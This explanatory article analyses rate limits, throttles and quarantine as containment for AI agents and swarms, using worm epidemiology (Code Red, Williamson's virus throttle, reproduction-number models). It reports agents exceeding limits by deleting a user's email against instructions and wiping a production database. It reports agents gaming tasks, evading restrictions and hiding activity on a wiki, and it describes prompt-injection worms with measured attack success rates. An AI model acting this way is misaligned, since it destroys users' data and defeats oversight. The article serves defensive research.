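# Rate limits as a way to contain fast-acting AI agents

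## What a rate limit on AI agents is meant to do

A rate limit caps how many times something can happen in a given period. For example, a login page may accept five wrong passwords and then make the visitor wait 15 minutes. This works without identifying who is a thief and who is a forgetful customer, because a thief wants millions of tries and a customer only three or four. AI agents can act, open network connections and use passwords faster than anyone can watch, and capping those rates might give people enough time to step in.

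Rate limiting is easy to confuse with throttling and quarantine. A throttle is a rate limit that delays events above the cap instead of refusing them. Quarantine means cutting off a machine, an agent or a credential completely.

### Agents and swarms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans again, keeping some memory between rounds. A step is usually a tool call. The model writes a request, such as running a command or fetching a web page, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. That software is the natural place for a rate limit, because a limit there holds whatever the model outputs.

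A swarm is many agents running at once on related work, whether or not one controller directs them. Companies now sell swarms as a product feature. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its Antigravity coding tool, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* runs up to 300 sub-agents and makes more than 4,000 tool calls on a single task.

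In the best-documented large case, the coding-tool company Cursor let a swarm of AI agents write a web browser from scratch for a week in January 2026, without human intervention (Fortune, 2026). Lin, the engineer who ran the project, reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents made about 10 million tool calls that week and peaked at roughly 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. In an interview published by the programmer Simon Willison, Cursor put the peak at about 2,000 agents running at once, though Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred.

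Ten million calls in a week is about 16 every second, day and night. If a reviewer needed five seconds to judge each call, more than eighty reviewers would have to be working at any given moment. But no single agent in the swarm was especially fast. Split among 2,000 agents, the calls come to one per agent every two minutes, or one every half minute if there were 500 agents. A cap of ten calls a minute for each agent would hardly ever have taken effect, even though the swarm as a whole was making about a thousand a minute. A limit therefore has to specify whose events it counts, because one that counts each agent separately can miss the high combined rate that people are worried about.

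By July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reported a peak of around 1,000 commits per second, some 3,600 times the January peak, and noted that code review and the other ways engineering teams coordinate run at human speed. In September, about 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working together on the proof described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and concludes that large swarms should be illegal. He offers no measurement to support his estimate, but the arithmetic above makes it hard to believe that the true figure is in the thousands. A rate limit is a milder proposal than a ban, because it would let the swarm run but is meant to keep it slow enough for whoever is responsible for it to keep up.

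### Mistakes, hijackings and agents acting on their own

What a limit has to do depends on what has gone wrong, and there are at least three quite different cases.

In the simplest case, a rate limit is meant to contain an agent that makes a mistake quickly. In late February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out an AI assistant called OpenClaw when it began mass-deleting her email, although she had told it to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she repeatedly messaged it to stop, could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show the agent searching the inbox twenty messages at a time, then moving on to what it labelled a "nuclear option", trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

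This incident is a strong case for a throttle, because the owner noticed the problem at once and knew how to stop the agent but didn't have enough time. A limit of ten deletions a minute would have let her stop it without rushing. The throttle would have to count messages rather than commands, since one command can trash a whole inbox. The model could disregard her instruction to confirm first because it was only text, but it could not disregard a throttle in the mail software.

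A rate limit can help only when an agent's mistake involves many actions in quick succession. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes a coding agent that misread a routine task and wiped the company's live database and all its backups. The outage lasted thirty hours. Deleting a database can take a single command, and a cap on commands per minute does not delay the first one.

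In the second case an outsider steers the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or email that the agent reads while working, and the model treats the text as an instruction. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) sort attacks on AI trading agents by where the attacker gets in. The attacker can feed the agents false information without tampering with them, take over an agent directly, or use agents he already controls to mislead everyone else by moving the market.

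In one simulation study, even a single fake headline led all three language models tested to sell their entire position. When hundreds of agents with the same habits traded in a simulated market, one headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. Each agent placed a single sell order, and the orders all arrived within one decision cycle, so a limit of one order a minute per agent would have let all 400 through. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs either. Two controls outside the model together prevented the crash, an automatic freeze on orders that takes effect without waiting for the model and a hard cap on losses. Real markets have other participants who might buy, but the results suggest fairly clearly that the number of events per agent can be the wrong quantity to cap when many agents react to the same thing.

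Some agents also spread, or act against their instructions, without any outsider telling them to. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, relays a Reuters report about a small German-language wiki for programmers. In late August, two researchers scanning the internet for unauthorised agent activity found more than 15,000 edits there, dating back to May, by AI agents that the article attributes to OpenAI. The agents had been using the wiki as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order in June, one agent left a pointer to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Speed played little part in this, since even if all 15,000 edits fell within one month, they averaged about one every three minutes across an unknown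 number of agents.

There is less evidence of agents copying themselves to new machines unprompted, which would be more alarming. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative. For the latter, it cites the UK AI Security Institute, which by 2025 had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the measured ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

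### Worms, and why researchers began to limit connections

A worm is malware that spreads over a network by copying itself from one machine to another. It spreads much faster than an ordinary virus because it doesn't need anyone to open an attachment or click on anything. The name goes back to 1982, when two researchers at Xerox used it for harmless maintenance programs that moved from workstation to workstation. The first well-known harmful worm infected several thousand machines in 1988. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes a period from 1998 to 2005 when individual hackers regularly released worms that reached thousands to tens of millions of systems.

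The Code Red worm prompted most of the research. It was released on 19 July 2001 and tried internet addresses at random, looking for a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that it infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, with 2,000 new infections a minute near the peak. Removing the flaw from most of the affected machines took sixteen days, and thousands still had it after six weeks. Nimda followed in September 2001 and was more likely to try addresses close to the machine it was already on. Slammer, in January 2003, spread in minutes, while Code Red had taken hours. Writing, testing and installing a patch takes days at best, so these worms had already spread as far as they could by the time a patch was ready.

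But they had a weakness. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among some 4.3 billion possible addresses, only about one in 12,000 of Code Red's attempts could succeed. To spread the worm, an infected machine had to contact enormous numbers of machines it had never dealt with before, which an ordinary office computer doesn't do. The login page relies on the same difference. An early project called La Brea tried to exploit it by answering attempts on unused addresses and keeping the connections open so that the worm would wait, but a worm that doesn't wait for replies easily gets around this. Moore and colleagues thought more highly of a proposal by a researcher named Williamson to limit how fast each computer can open connections to new machines. If every machine had this limit, they wrote, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, with little harm to normal traffic, though it would still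 grow exponentially.

The weakness may carry over to worms driven by AI agents. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that inspects each target and devises an attack to suit it. The researchers released it in an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common vulnerabilities. Over fifteen seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of about 20 machines, or roughly three a day. This is far slower than Code Red, but the worm doesn't need to spread fast because it eventually compromises a large share of the machines it attacks.

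The laboratory worm built by Guan and colleagues also runs on a freely downloadable model, using the graphics processors of machines it has taken over. An AI company can limit what its customers' agents do, but it cannot limit a worm like this, and Guan and colleagues call rate limiting by AI providers "structurally irrelevant" to it. Any limit would have to be applied by the networks and machines under attack. The researchers left out features that would help the worm hide, so a hostile version would presumably be harder to find. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) relays a warning that small AI models could be capable of spreading across vulnerable smart devices within months.

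### Slowing, stopping and repairing

A defence can slow harm, stop it or repair it, and much confusion comes from expecting one kind of defence to do what another does. A rate limit slows harm, but on its own it leaves the agent or worm running, and given enough time the damage will be the same. Stopping the harm requires some form of quarantine, such as unplugging the machine, ending the agent's process or cancelling its password. Repair means removing the flaw that let the trouble in and undoing the damage, for example by patching the server or restoring the inbox from a backup.

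Moore and colleagues divided the defences slightly differently, into prevention (having fewer vulnerable machines to begin with), treatment (patching and disinfecting machines) and containment (anything that keeps infected machines from reaching healthy ones). They favoured containment because it could act quickly and leave time for treatment. During the Code Red outbreak, administrators applied containment by hand, blocking web traffic at their firewalls and isolating infected machines. This protected parts of the internet but did not halt the worm.

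The case for rate limits on agents is that slowing an agent gives people time to stop it, and stopping it gives them time to repair the damage. This can fail in two ways. The limit may not slow the harm enough, since a single command can delete a database. Or people may have enough time and still not stop the agents. On the German wiki, the administrator was deleting pages in June, and the agents made backup pages to get around the clean-up. It is also unclear whether the argument should depend on people at all. Moore and colleagues favored containment partly because they hoped software could do it without waiting for anyone, and the order freeze that worked in Wang and Saxena's market was also automatic.

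A rate limit on an agent could cap any of three rates. The first is the rate of actions, which can be counted as tool calls or, better, as what the calls do, such as deleting messages, changing files or placing orders. Yue's inbox needed this kind of limit. The second is the rate of connections, especially to machines that the agent or its host has not contacted before. Worm researchers studied this limit, and it has by far the longest record of measurement. The third is the rate at which an agent uses credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that identify it to a system. An agent with a valid credential doesn't need to break in. It may make very few connections, all to machines set up to accept them, in which case the limit has to count how often the agent uses the credential and on how many systems.

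## How slower spread turns into time for a response

The time a rate limit provides has to be measured against how fast the problem grows. Ten extra minutes are plenty if the problem doubles once a day, but close to worthless if it doubles every minute. Researchers studying computer worms borrowed the mathematics for this from the study of infectious disease.

### Spread with nobody responding

The simplest model sorts vulnerable machines into two groups, susceptible and infected. If i is the infected fraction, then

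di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The left side is how fast i grows. On the right, βi is the rate at which infected machines reach vulnerable ones, and (1 − i) is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. The constant β equals vp, where v is the attempt rate, or how many targets one infected machine tries per second, and p is the probability that one attempt compromises a new target.

At the start almost nothing is infected, so (1 − i) is close to 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt = vpi. This is ordinary exponential growth, in which i grows by a factor of e^(vpt) after t seconds. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives

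doubling time = ln 2 / (vp) ≈ 0.69 / (vp)

Code Red's p was the one in 12,000 mentioned earlier, or about 0.000084. Moore and colleagues assumed that each infected machine tried 10 addresses a second, which gives a vp of about 0.00084 per second and a doubling time of about 14 minutes. Starting from a single machine, the worm reaches half of the vulnerable machines in a little over four hours.

Now suppose a throttle limited every machine to one attempt per second. The doubling time would become 2.3 hours, and the worm would take about 42 hours to reach half of the machines. Time appears in the equation's solution only in the product vpt, so a smaller v stretches the curve along the time axis without changing its height, and the worm still eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

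One reason not to take the numbers too literally is luck. Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but the researchers had to allow for 80% to cover 95 of the outbreaks. A worm that happens to find its first few victims early stays ahead from then on. The researchers therefore judged defences by the bad cases rather than the average.

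The model worm also seems to spread faster than the real one did. In the model, new infections peak when half of the machines are infected, at a rate of vp/4 times the 360,000 vulnerable machines, or about 4,500 a minute. The real Code Red infected about 2,000 machines a minute near its peak. If speed alone explains the gap, the real worm spread at a bit less than half the modelled pace, with a doubling time closer to half an hour.

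A throttle's benefit is also easy to lose. If ten times as many machines have the flaw, p is ten times larger, and a tenfold throttle only slows the outbreak to its original speed.

### Removing machines before they infect others

The equation so far has no response in it. Suppose that someone, or some piece of software, cuts off each infected machine after an average time D. D is the reaction time, and it includes noticing the infection, deciding what to do and doing it. In that time the machine makes vD attempts, of which a share p succeed. The reproduction number, meaning the number of new infections that one infection causes before its removal, is therefore

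R = vpD

If R is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, it grows until the worm starts to run out of fresh victims. The response has to satisfy

D < 1/(vp)

The right-hand side is the average time an infected machine takes to find its first victim. For Code Red, this is about 20 minutes at 10 attempts a second and about 3.3 hours at one attempt a second. Moore and colleagues found the same 20-minute threshold when they simulated a system that blocked infected machines one by one.

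The deadline also equals the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.4 doubling times. A defender who can see how quickly an outbreak is doubling can therefore work out how fast removal must be without knowing v or p separately.

A throttle alone never brings R below 1, because without removal D is infinite, and so R = vpD is infinite for any v above zero. But cutting v tenfold gives responders ten times as long to act.

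Moore and colleagues took 24 hours as a fair minimum for highly motivated specialists to develop and deploy a fix. If removal also took 24 hours, a throttle would have to hold each machine to fewer than one attempt every seven seconds or so to keep R below 1. That is about 70 times slower than Code Red. An ordinary office computer might still work well enough with such a limit on connections to new machines, but a busy server probably wouldn't.

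### When the speed of an infected machine changes over time

Real defences don't usually hold a machine at one speed and then remove it at one fixed moment. A machine may run freely for a minute, then slowly while a queue builds up, then not at all. In 2006, Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues, in *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, put all such cases into one formula. They define a slow-down factor θ(t), which is the fraction of its full speed at which a machine still attacks t seconds after its infection. The machine then makes vθ(t) attempts per second, and

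R = vp ∫ θ(t) dt

with the integral running from the moment of infection onwards. The integral can be read as time at full speed. An hour at a tenth of full speed counts as six minutes.

For pure quarantine, θ(t) is the probability that the machine is still connected after t seconds, and the integral is the average time to removal. The spread of removal times around that average doesn't affect R, but a few slow removals can raise the average a lot. Suppose a team facing Code Red at full speed removes 90% of infected machines after 10 minutes and the rest after three hours. The average is 27 minutes, which is over the 20-minute limit, so the outbreak grows.

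With a tenfold throttle alone, θ(t) stays at 0.1 forever, so the integral is infinite, as before. If the throttle is combined with removal after D, the integral is 0.1D.

Williamson's throttle, which Moore and colleagues had liked, combines the two. New connections wait in a queue that releases c of them per second, and the machine loses its network connection once q requests are waiting. If the machine's legitimate software makes w attempts a second on top of the worm's v, then θ(t) is c/(v + w) until the queue is full, which takes q/(v + w − c) seconds, and zero afterwards. If a worm makes 10 attempts a second on an otherwise idle machine, with c at one per second and q at 100, the queue fills in 11 seconds, during which 11 attempts get out. With Code Red's success chance, R is about 0.001. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the cut-off, which a worm too slow to fill the queue would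 not trigger.

Ganesh and colleagues also worked out what happens on each side of the threshold. When R is below 1, the total number of infections settles at the starting number divided by (1 − R), so R of 0.5 doubles the initial damage and R of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At exactly 1 the total grows in a straight line. Above 1 it grows exponentially at a rate ν that solves

vp ∫ e^(−νt) θ(t) dt = 1

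and the doubling time is ln 2/ν. So a response that misses the deadline isn't necessarily useless. For a throttled Code Red, the deadline was 3.3 hours. If removal takes exactly four hours instead, R is 1.2 and the outbreak doubles about every seven hours, compared with 2.3 hours if nobody removes anything. If it takes six hours, the doubling time is already down to about three. A near miss still slows the outbreak a great deal, and a bad miss hardly does.

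Ganesh and colleagues conclude that a defence must either hold R below 1 or keep the outbreak's doubling time about as long as it takes to develop a patch, which they put at days. A throttle without quarantine might be enough only in the second case. It would have to be very strict, and somebody would still have to finish the patch.

### An epidemic of agents

The same reasoning applies to any kind of infection. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied a similar model to OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted emails from Summer Yue's inbox. They first built a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw in an isolated network. Across 2,250 trials with five language models, the attack took over a new agent 63% of the time, ranging from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant. They then projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents, roughly the number in use, assuming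 each infected agent was in contact with five others per cycle of interaction.

In this projection, unlike in the Code Red model, a cleaned agent can catch the infection again. Each cycle a share γ of infected agents is clean again, through an operator resetting the configuration for instance. The outbreak therefore settles at a level where new infections balance the cleaning. With N agents, k contacts per cycle and success chance p, that level is

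I* = N(1 − γc/βc), where βc = ln(1 + kp) and γc = −ln(1 − γ)

For the least resistant model, the paper labels its curve with an R of 4.20, which is five contacts times 0.84. This R counts the new infections an infected agent causes in one cycle, whereas a reproduction number usually counts all the infections it causes until it is removed. The figure to compare with 1 is βc/γc, which Zhang and colleagues give as 21 to 32, depending on the model, when operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. At that rate, 95 to 97% of agents end up infected. If operators clean half of the infected agents every cycle, the ratio works out at 1.6 to 2.4, and 37 to 58% of agents are still infected at any time.

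The equation needs logarithms because it uses continuous time, while the measurements are per cycle. If one infected agent infects 4.2 others in a cycle, there are then 5.2 infected agents, and ln 5.2 is the continuous growth rate that gives the same result. This conversion seems reasonable, but it affects the answers. Zhang and colleagues find that the outbreak ends if agents contact only one other per cycle and operators clean half of the infected agents each time. In the converted model, one infected agent becomes 1.63 after a cycle, and cleaning halves that to 0.82, so the infection dies out. This assumes that cleaning also catches agents infected during the same cycle. If it reaches only those already infected when the cycle began, 0.5 of the old infections and 0.63 new ones remain, a total of 1.13, and the outbreak grows. The result at one contact per cycle is therefore too close to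 the threshold between growth and decline to rely on.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning more often cannot by itself prevent compromise on this scale, but their equations don't quite support this. Even for the least resistant model, cleaning 81% of infected agents per cycle would bring the ratio below 1. Whether anyone could clean that many depends on how long a cycle lasts, and the projection measures time only in cycles.

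The projection also probably overestimates how fast spread would be in the real world. It treats the network as uniform and every agent as equally exposed. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, since people might notice odd requests and other messages would compete for an agent's attention.

### Longer cycles or fewer contacts

A rate limit could slow such an outbreak by making each cycle take longer or by capping how many other agents one agent contacts per cycle.

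Lengthening cycles does not change R in the model as it stands. Contacts and cleaning both happen per cycle, so if a cycle takes a day instead of an hour, the outbreak takes 24 times as long and the same share of agents is infected at the end. Capping contacts does lower R, because a lower k reduces βc and leaves γ unchanged. Each cycle then has fewer infections but the same amount of cleaning.

But the first result holds only if cleaning slows down along with the agents, as it would if an operator checked each agent after every hundred actions. A security team works by the clock, so limiting the agents doesn't slow its cleaning. Suppose a cycle takes an hour and a team cleans 5% of infected agents per hour. With the least resistant model, 97% of agents end up infected. If a limit stretches the cycle to a day, with five contacts per cycle as before, and the team still cleans 5% an hour, it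 cleans about 71% of infected agents in each cycle, and the infected share settles at about 25%. Once a cycle takes longer than about 32 hours, the outbreak dies out. The limit works for the same reason as the tenfold throttle on Code Red, which is that D stays fixed while v falls.

When cleaning is slow, a cap on contacts has to be very strict. With 5% cleaned per cycle and the average success chance of 63%, the cap would have to be below one contact every twelve cycles, which is closer to a ban on communication than a limit.

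The small outbreaks simulated in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) fit this picture. Each simulated group had 30 people with their own AI assistants, and an infection passed between assistants only when their users exchanged files. R was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on, depending on the language model, and later fell below 1 as fewer clean assistants remained. An assistant typically took about 10 time steps to infect another, mainly because of how often the schedule gave assistants a turn. Longer waits between turns would presumably have slowed the outbreak without changing R. The early estimates of R rest on only 19 to 30 infections per model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the highest estimate.

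R is an average, and individual assistants can differ widely from it. In these simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the infections that the researchers could trace. A cap based on the typical assistant might not restrict the few that cause most of the infections. A cap might also miss them because it counts the wrong thing. In one run, a single file infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. A limit on how many files an assistant writes would have counted that file once, so the limit would have to count how many assistants read each file.

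The same file also makes the response take longer. In the worm models, cutting off an infected machine sets θ(t) to zero. But an infected file goes on infecting its readers after someone has cut off the assistant that wrote it, so D has to run until the file is gone as well. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes one chain of infections that stalled for 23 time steps and then reached five more assistants, so a defender can't take a lull as proof that the chain has ended.

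### Outbreaks with more than one kind of agent

Swarms often contain agents with different jobs, and a single R can obscure which of them drives an outbreak. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to such swarms. The paper was motivated by incidents such as this year's intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents taking part in the attack. In its version of the model, an unsafe plan spreads from the agent that comes up with it to others that adopt it, and there may be no attacker.

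The first part of the model covers how outbreaks start. Suppose each decision has a small probability of spontaneously going wrong, which the model calls a seed. The chance of at least one seed is close to the sum of those probabilities when the sum is small, and it becomes nearly certain with enough decisions. If the probability were one in a million per call, the 10 million tool calls behind Cursor's web browser would have produced about ten seeds. A rate limit would have spread them over a longer time without preventing any, because the job would still have needed the same calls.

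The second part covers what happens after a seed. For every pair of agent types a and b, Wu and colleagues define

K(b,a) = (λ/γ) × q

where λ is the rate at which an infected agent of type a passes material to agents of type b, γ is the rate at which type a recovers or is contained, and q is the average chance that the recipient adopts the plan. These numbers form a matrix, and R is its spectral radius, which is the growth factor per generation once the mix of types has settled down. With one type of agent, this reduces to R = dq, where d is the number of handoffs an infected agent makes before it recovers. That is vpD in other letters.

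An invented example shows why the matrix is useful. Suppose an infected coordinator hands work to ten workers before anyone catches it, each worker reports back to one coordinator, and the chance of adoption is 40% in both directions. Looking at workers alone would miss the outbreak, because each infected worker infects only 0.4 coordinators on average. An infected coordinator infects four workers, and those four together infect 1.6 coordinators, so the outbreak grows by 60% every two steps and R is the square root of 1.6, about 1.26. Capping each coordinator at five handoffs lowers the 1.6 to 0.8, so the outbreak dies out without any limit on the workers.

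Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents continue an unsafe plan they inherit, though they didn't measure λ or γ. In 20 scenarios, they gave an agent the history of a half-finished task that was about to end in a forbidden action and told it to continue. Four models carried out the forbidden action in 40 to 95% of cases, compared with 0 to 5% on normal tasks. One DeepSeek model did so in 40% of cases when asked outright and in 85% when it inherited the half-finished task. If the 40 to 95% rates were used as q in the spread model, three handoffs before containment would put R above 1 for all four AI models.

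They probably aren't quite the same. The experiment counted forbidden actions but didn't test whether the agent would also pass the plan on, and another model wrote the task histories for the experiment. Wu and colleagues say explicitly that R has to be estimated in a real deployment. Still, the gap between 5% and 85% is a good reason not to infer from an agent's clean record that it would resist a bad example.

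The model also shows fairly clearly what each defence does. Training agents not to spontaneously go wrong reduces the number of seeds but does not change R. Training them to distrust inherited plans lowers q, restricting communication lowers λ, and quarantine raises γ. A cap on messages lowers λ only if it covers the paths agents actually use, which may not be the official ones. Wu and colleagues showed that two supposedly separate runs of one coding agent could pass data to each other over a network that the container software set up by default.

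### Why the success chance matters most

Halving any of the three quantities in R = vpD halves R, but some of them vary more than others. Code Red's chance of success was 0.000084, while the average in the OpenClaw experiments was 0.63, about 7,500 times higher. Part of that gap exists because language models follow instructions too readily, but most of it comes from where the attempts are sent.

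Wang and Saxena contrast worms like Code Red, which guess their targets at random, with worms among AI agents, which find theirs through contact lists, retrieved documents and shared channels. The targets on an agent's contact list exist and are set up to read what it sends. Moore and colleagues mention the extreme case for ordinary worms, in which every attempt hits a vulnerable machine and β equals v. They thought this very unlikely for a worm that chooses targets at random, but an agent that can look up its targets comes close to it.

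The table gives the deadline 1/(vp) for a few combinations. The attempt rates for agents are illustrative, and the success chances come from the experiments.

| Case | Attempt rate | Success chance | Doubling time | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 10 per second | 0.000084 | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Code Red, throttled | 1 per second | 0.000084 | 2.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
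| Agents, average in Zhang and colleagues | 1 per second | 0.63 | 1.1 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| The same agents | 1 per minute | 0.63 | 1.1 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| The same agents | 1 per hour | 0.63 | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |

A limit of one new contact per second gives defenders more than three hours against Code Red but less than two seconds against the agents. Giving them three hours against the agents would require a limit of about one new contact every two hours. An agent that files expenses for a single person could work under that limit, but one that answers customers' email could not.

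So it may be easier to lower p than v, and a reduction in one can offset an increase in the other. Wang and Saxena define R as the number of agents that read a message times the chance that a reader is deceived and passes it on. As a rough upper limit on that chance, they use the success rates of planted instructions against recent models. The most resistant model in one test followed them 10.7% of the time, and at that rate a message needs ten readers before R exceeds 1. Another model followed them 29.6% of the time, so four readers are enough. An outbreak isn't certain even when R exceeds 1, because the first few infections often cause no others. With the most resistant model, a single infected agent starts a lasting outbreak only 14% of the time with ten readers per message, and 85% of the time with twenty.

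Limiting how often agents post does less to slow spread on shared forums, where one post may reach every agent in a swarm. Having ten times as many readers per message cancels the benefit of making the model ten times harder to fool. A limit of one post an hour still permits a thousand attempts an hour if a thousand agents read each post.

The defences that Zhang and colleagues tested on OpenClaw also mostly lower p. Written warnings in an agent's instructions cut the attack's success from 65% to between 55% and 37%, depending on how specific they were. In the converted model with half of the infected agents cleaned each cycle, the best warnings don't stop the outbreak at five contacts per cycle, and neither does a cap of two contacts without warnings. Combining the best warnings with the cap narrowly stops it, since each infected agent then leaves an average of about 0.87 infected agents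 after each cycle.

Blocking the commands that an infected agent could run stopped the harmful payload, but agents still became infected and passed the infection on at nearly the usual rate. This kind of limit makes an outbreak less damaging and harder to see but barely changes R. Running the agent's tools in a sealed-off, disposable environment reduced the success rate to zero, because changes to the agent's own configuration disappeared when the session ended. With p at zero, contacts don't need to be limited, at least for this attack. But Zhang and colleagues found 50 real configurations online, from backups and active deployments, and none had the setting switched on.

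A worm with a high chance of success can still spread slowly. The laboratory worm built by Guan and colleagues spread to 20 machines in a week. If its growth was roughly exponential, it doubled about every day and a half, and removing each infected machine within about two days would have been enough to stop it. Defenders would have that much time without a throttle, and one set at one new connection per second would probably never take effect. The main difficulty is noticing such a worm at all. Ganesh and colleagues did not analyze worms that take their targets from an infected machine's own records, because the traffic from these worms may be hard to tell from normal use.

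## The virus throttle, which delays connections to new machines

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed a virus throttle that slows a computer's connections to new machines but not its repeat connections. He argued that this does little harm to ordinary use, because a healthy computer opens connections fairly slowly and mostly to machines it has used recently, such as its mail server, while a fast worm depends on connecting to new ones.

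### How the throttle works

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built the throttle as an addition to the Linux operating system. It inspects everything the computer sends and picks out the short messages that open a connection. It then compares each message's destination with a list of up to five recent addresses, the "working set":

- If the address is on the list, the message goes out immediately.
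- If the address is not on the list but the list has a free place, the message goes out immediately and the address fills the place.
- If the address is not on the list and the list is full, the message joins a queue.

Once a second, the throttle releases the message at the front of the queue, along with any others waiting for the same address. It then adds that address to the list and removes the oldest one. If nothing is waiting and the list is full, it still removes the oldest address, which leaves one place for the next new connection. So if a computer has sent nothing for a while and then contacts three new machines, the first connection opens at once, the second within a second and the third within two. Meanwhile, the computer can open any number of connections to machines on the list.

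When 100 requests are waiting, the throttle cuts off connections to familiar machines as well as new ones. Twycross and Williamson observed a range of users and found that the queue rarely grew beyond a handful of requests, so a limit of 100 left a wide margin.

The throttle acts only on outgoing connections, so a computer that has one can still catch the worm. The benefit goes to everyone else, which gives the computer's owner less reason to install one. In the tests, the worm infected Windows inside a virtual machine, while the throttle ran in the Linux system underneath, where the worm couldn't easily switch it off. A throttle for an AI agent that can run commands on its own machine would similarly need to run outside the system the agent controls.

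### How quickly it stops a worm

With one release per second, a queue limit of 100 and an otherwise idle computer, the previous section's formula for this throttle reduces to

stopping time ≈ 100 / (v − 1) seconds

where v is the number of new machines the worm tries per second. Because one request leaves the queue each second, the number of connections that escape is roughly the stopping time in seconds.

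Twycross and Williamson measured the stopping time for Nimda, for Slammer and for a harmless test worm whose speed they could set.

| Worm | Attempts per second | Stopping time by the formula | Measured stopping time | Connections that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.26 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.56 s | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.69 s | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 80 | 1.27 s | 1.04 s | 1 |
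| Test worm | 100 | 1.01 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 150 | 0.67 s | 0.21 s | 0 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.50 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The formula works fairly well up to 100 attempts a second, but above that the throttle was much quicker than the formula predicts. Putting 100 requests into the queue in 0.02 seconds requires 5,000 requests a second, so the fast worms probably started with a burst instead of spacing their attempts evenly.

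Nimda's speed is unclear. The paper's table gives 120 connections a second, but its text gives about 200. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, a 2004 paper by Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, including Williamson, gives around 400. For a worm at 400 connections a second, the formula gives exactly the measured stopping time of 0.25 seconds, but this may be a coincidence, since the throttle stopped the test worm about as quickly at 150. At any of these speeds, the throttle stopped Nimda in less than a second.

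Slower worms make more connections before the throttle cuts them off. A worm that attempts two connections a second is cut off after 100 seconds, when it has made about 100 connections. One that attempts less than one new connection a second never fills the queue, so it is never cut off. With Code Red's chance of success, 100 connections would cause an average of 0.008 new infections, so they would hardly matter. For the OpenClaw agents in the previous section, which had an average success chance of 63%, even five connections would cause about three new infections.

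To keep R below 1 for those agents, the throttle would have to let through fewer than 1.6 connections on average before cutting an agent off. With a queue limit of 100, it does this only if the infected agent tries more than 64 new contacts a second. A queue limit of 10 would lower that threshold to a little over seven a second, but would also cut off more legitimate software.

### Why delaying is gentler than refusing

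Twycross and Williamson chose to delay the extra connections rather than refuse them because such a simple rule will sometimes affect legitimate software. A program may stop working if the throttle refuses its connection, but a user may not notice a connection that opens a second late. Since a mistaken delay does little harm, the throttle can act on weak evidence and without asking an administrator.

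The queue also detects the worm. Its length is a running total of how far new connections have exceeded one a second. If a user opens ten new connections at once, the queue grows to about ten and then empties. A worm adds requests faster than they leave, so its queue keeps growing. A throttle that refused connections instead of queuing them would need a separate counter to distinguish a worm from a user's brief burst.

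Delaying a connection can lengthen the queue, because software that gets no reply sends its opening message again and the throttle counts each repeat as another request. The throttle limits this growth by releasing all the messages for one address together.

Twycross and Williamson installed the throttle on several researchers' computers and heard no complaints. They also replayed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulated throttle, which let most of it pass without delay and flagged none of it as a worm. Both results were preliminary. Busy servers and web browsers are harder cases than a typical office computer.

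### Nimda on sixteen machines

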